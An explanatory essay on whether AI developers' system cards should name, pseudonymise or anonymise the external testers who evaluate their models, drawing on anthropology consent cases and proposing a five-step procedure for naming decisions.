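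Participants can also make different choices for different audiences, such as allowing a detail in a journal article but not in a report to their own support group. A tester could let a developer give her name to a regulator but not print it in the public card. Kaiser thinks few people would withdraw their material if offered the form. She says cases like Rachel's are rare, but they may be more common in AI testing, where a panel can consist of three chemists from a small field.

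### Letting people choose a pseudonym

Some researchers let participants invent their own pseudonyms. Marnie Jane Thomson, who studies Congolese refugees in a Tanzanian camp, says in American Ethnologist that she contacts people while writing and asks what to call them. One replied by text, "You can use the name Vinii." Thomson also changes details such as ethnicity or migration route, with the person's approval. She has used official names when someone had left the camp and the text seemed unlikely to cause trouble.

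Thomson doesn't offer aid workers and government officials this choice, and identifies them only by a general job title. Some of them disagree with camp procedures and could face retaliation from colleagues. She admits that the practice also protects her access to the camp, which depends on officials' goodwill. Developers should be equally candid about their interest in leaving testers unnamed.

A pseudonym can mean a great deal to the person who chose it. In *Choose Your Name*, Adem (2026) describes interviews with Ethiopian migrant women in the United Arab Emirates. One chose Rabia, the name her late father had used for her. Another chose Ekram, which she had used years earlier as a migrant in Saudi Arabia. Few people in Dubai know her by that name, but someone who knew her in Saudi Arabia might.

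A pseudonym with a history therefore does little to hide a person's identity. In *What's in a Name?*, a 2022 Open University article with the same title as the study of American audit partners, a researcher recalls that several participants chose their own initials, which could have identified them in such a small study. One switched to "Mr" and the initial of his surname, which could still have identified him because he was the only man, and eventually settled on "Churchill".

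For most testers, a one-off pseudonym would be more useful than meaningful, because it would let readers see that the chemist who gave a low score in one part of a card also found an error in another. The developer should check that the pseudonym isn't close to the tester's real name or to one she has used online. But it shouldn't insist that she pick one. Times Higher Education's *Six questions researchers should ask before assigning pseudonyms* (2026) warns that choosing a pseudonym is an extra task that could put people off taking part.

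### Two communities that asked for real names

*Obtain Informed Consent and Necessary Permissions*, part of the American Anthropological Association's current principles, still cites the two hypothetical cases from the association's 1987 handbook.

In the first, from the American Anthropological Association's case "Anonymity Declined", Mira Walton writes a book about a Melanesian village of about 1,500 people. It covers family feuds, a theft and an accusation that the headman mismanaged community resources. She disguises the village and everyone in it. When she returns with copies, the villagers find the book accurate but are surprised that she got all the names wrong. At a meeting of more than 60 people, they tell her that her next book should name the village and anyone who asks or agrees to be named.

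Walton sends a nearly finished manuscript to a trusted friend in the village and asks whether people still want real names. She gets no answer to that question, so she keeps the pseudonyms, except where she thinks a statement would please the person it describes.

Walton was right to want people to read the book before deciding, and not to treat silence as a yes. But she relied on one friend to answer for a whole village. The villagers had asked her, more precisely, to name the individuals who agreed, and she could have asked them while she was still there. Her exception also replaces their judgement of what is flattering with her own.

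In the American Anthropological Association's other case, "Anonymity Revisited", Mary Jones studies health care in a Black urban community in the United States. Members of the local health centre read her draft articles and ask why she has not named the centre or the town. They leave the decision to her, but say she should at least name some of the people who helped. Jones withholds both place names because her later publications might contain more sensitive material. She thanks some of the helpers by name in footnotes.

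Jones refuses only part of the request, and her compromise resembles a system card that thanks testers in one place and reports their findings in another. But a reader who recognised two or three of the people in the footnotes could probably work out the town.

### When the tester can't decide alone

A tester may want credit that someone else can block. Members of OpenAI's network, for example, work under non-disclosure agreements. If a developer names a tester without loosening her agreement, reporters will know whom to call, but she may be unable to tell them whether the card is right. A developer that names a tester should therefore also let her discuss and dispute what the card says about her work.

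Her employer may also have a say in whether she is named. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. A researcher who let a developer name her could reveal to colleagues and outsiders that she had held this access, which might interest thieves. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* page reported that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed the organisation's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

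An employer's approval can be necessary, but it can't replace the tester's own consent. A university press office might be glad to see its virologist named in a famous company's system card even if she isn't. Under the Canadian policy for research, an order from the authorities leaves no room for voluntary consent.

Evaluators can depend on a developer for access as well as money. METR wasn't paid for its work on Mythos 5.1, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides one. METR's updates page lists six reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and internal systems between March and November 2026. An individual researcher whose career depends on such access may find it hard to refuse when a developer wants to name her, or to insist on being named when the developer prefers not to.

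### Naming two of three

On a small panel, naming one person with their consent can expose another. Suppose a card reports that three chemists gave scores of 3, 3 and 0, and one or both of the chemists who gave a 3 agree to be named beside their scores. The table shows the chance that a reader guessing at random identifies who gave the 0. It covers two readers: one who knows the three panel members, and one who has only a list of twelve possible members that includes all three.

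| Names printed beside scores | Reader who knows the panel | Reader with twelve candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 8% |
| One of the chemists who gave a 3 | 50% | 9% |
| Both chemists who gave a 3 | 100% | 10% |

If a card names two of a panel's three chemists beside their scores, colleagues who know the panel can identify the third, but strangers learn almost nothing about who that is. If the card also thanks all three in its acknowledgements, every reader can identify the third. On a small panel, a developer can safely print the full list of members or put some names beside scores, but not both, unless every member agrees.

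Naming the dissenter, who gave the only 0, reveals even more, because anyone who knows the panel can then tell that the other two both gave a 3. The developer should therefore ask all three before acting on anybody's answer, and let them answer conditionally, such as "name me only if someone else stays unnamed too".

Under the Government of Canada's policy, a researcher may accept a participant's wish to give up anonymity as long as this doesn't compromise the welfare of other participants. In *Anonymising interview data*, Saunders, Kitzinger and Kitzinger (2015) describe a study of more than 50 people with a relative in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. Some wanted real names used, because they felt that the injury and then the health system had taken away the patient's identity. The researchers reluctantly avoided real names where they could negotiate it, partly because naming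 one family could identify others in such a small population.

They sometimes gave the same person two pseudonyms so that readers couldn't combine her quotations and identify her. A developer shouldn't copy this, because readers would count one expert as two. The developer could instead omit her label from one of the passages.

### When silence looks suspicious

An unnamed tester attracts no attention when hardly any testers are named, but does when most are. Suppose 20 people test a model and four of them oppose its release. If the card names nobody, readers who know these totals should give any one tester a 20% chance of being an opponent. If the developer instead offers to name everyone, and two of the four opponents and two of the 16 others decline, half of the unnamed testers are opponents. The other two may have only wanted privacy, but readers who know that opponents decline more often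 have reason to suspect them too.

METR similarly warns its staff that confirming they don't have access to something reveals information by exclusion, so its policy includes standard responses to sensitive questions. A developer could use one standard sentence for every unnamed tester, such as "We offer all testers a choice about being named and do not give individual reasons." It should also report unnamed testers' conclusions as fully as named testers' conclusions, so that readers don't have to guess them.

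### A procedure in five steps

The following procedure combines these practices with the lessons from peer review and auditing. It is a synthesis, not an established standard.

1. **Ask after drafting the findings.** The developer explains the options before testing starts and notes each tester's provisional answer, but she decides only once she has read the draft. Reviewers who chose after finishing their reviews were more likely to sign favourable ones, so the card should report how many testers changed their answer at this stage.
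2. **Check for harm to her and to others.** She says what she fears from strangers, employers, governments or the developer, and the developer tells her about any trouble earlier testers have had. Both consider what her name would reveal about the rest of the panel and anyone else who helped her.
3. **Choose the least disguise that is safe.** They start with her name beside her finding. If that is too risky, they try listing her name separately, then a pseudonym or her organisation's name, and then a role description. They stop at the first form that reduces the risk enough, which may differ in order from one tester to another.
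4. **Let her approve the wording.** She approves what the card says about her work, including its limits, but can't veto the developer's own conclusions. If they can't agree on what she found, the card prints both accounts. If she doesn't reply, her name stays out.
5. **Record the reason when a name is withheld.** The record states who made the decision and what harm they had in mind, in no more detail than necessary, because a court might demand it. Somebody outside the team releasing the model should be able to inspect it.

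The last step matters most when the tester wanted to be named and the developer refused. Without a record, nobody could later tell whether the developer did so to keep her safe or to avoid bad publicity.

For a panel of three, this might take a few emails and a short call. It would take longer for 100 red-teamers, but most could use a form like Kaiser's, and only those who raise a concern would need a call.

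### Five testers

The table shows what a card might print about five invented testers after these steps.

| Tester | What the card might print |
|---|---|
| An academic who tested for bias | "Ines Valcourt, a sociologist, compared 600 job references that the model wrote for men and women. It described women as 'helpful' twice as often. She did not test other kinds of text." |
| A biological-weapons specialist | "A virologist with more than ten years in biodefence, whose only income from AI companies is her fee for this test, found two serious errors in the model's plan." |
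| A government evaluator | "Four staff of the national AI institute tested the model for six days. The institute approved this summary." |
| A low-paid crowd worker | "About 400 crowd workers compared answers. One of them, credited at her request as mossgate, found a new way past the safeguards." |
| An expert who disagrees with the developer | "One of three chemists scored the model 0 and disagrees with our conclusion. Her reasons, in her own words, follow." |

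The academic is the easiest case. Valcourt's publications already connect her with research on discrimination, so naming her in the card adds little to her exposure and lets other researchers ask her about her method. The developer should still check whether the subject might attract abuse, and whether students or volunteers who helped her could be identified through her. A student who wrote half of the test prompts should have the same choice about credit as she does.

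Before naming a biological-weapons specialist, a developer should consider that someone may want what she knows. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a Canadian argument for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their methods but withhold sensitive details about weapons. The argument concerns information, but a name could lead an attacker to a person who remembers the same details. Instead of naming her, the card could include a government institute's statement that it has checked her qualifications. If she already speaks publicly about testing the developer's models, a separate list could include her name at little extra risk.

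The government evaluator needs her employer's permission to be named. Readers already know from the institute's name who is accountable for the finding, so naming her would add little unless she has a personal reason to want credit. If her superiors want her named and she doesn't, her refusal should stand, because she is the one who might later travel to a country whose government dislikes her work. The institute's head could sign for the whole team instead.

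Individual credit is impractical for most of the 400 crowd workers, and with so many, nobody will draw conclusions from one missing name. But the developer should offer credit to the worker who found a new attack, through the platform and in a language she reads well. It shouldn't pay her extra to agree. The Canadian policy warns against incentives large enough to make people disregard risks, and a bonus that an engineer would ignore might be a week's income to her. She could take the credit under a handle and keep her legal name private.

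The dissenting expert is the hardest case, because the developer has a reason to keep her anonymous and may also have a reason to name her, if it thinks readers will dismiss her. She should decide whether to be named, and the card should print her reasons either way. If she wants to be named, the developer has to consult the other two chemists, because naming her would reveal their scores to anyone who knows who was on the panel. They should be able to object if they can point to a specific harm, such as a threat, but not just to avoid embarrassment. Otherwise a majority chosen and paid by the developer could stop a critic from speaking under her own name.

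### Where reasonable people would still differ

People who accept all five steps might still disagree about whether to overrule a tester for her own good. Adem overruled one of the migrant women, who had insisted on her real name. The political climate later changed, and he used a pseudonym because he feared new risks for her. He still wonders whether he was protective or paternalistic. He could perhaps have asked her again, as he did with another participant.

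An expert tester can usually judge her own risks well, so a developer should normally warn her about the risks of being named and then follow her wishes. Weapons specialists may be an exception, because someone could force information out of them and use it to harm many other people. Some would let the developer refuse to name a specialist for that reason alone. Others would reply that she already lives with this risk, and that her government or employer can judge it better than a company with a product to sell.

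A less obvious disagreement is over whether some testers should have a choice about being named. The Government of Canada's policy recognises that in some critical research, anonymity would stop people in power from being held accountable. An expert whose judgement helps a company release a dangerous model may have this kind of power, which would be a reason for the public to know who she is, although the company decides whether to release the model and can ignore her. Compulsory naming is easier to defend for someone who certifies a developer's overall safety claims, as a lead auditor will in Illinois, than for a chemist who spends two days scoring a model's answers.
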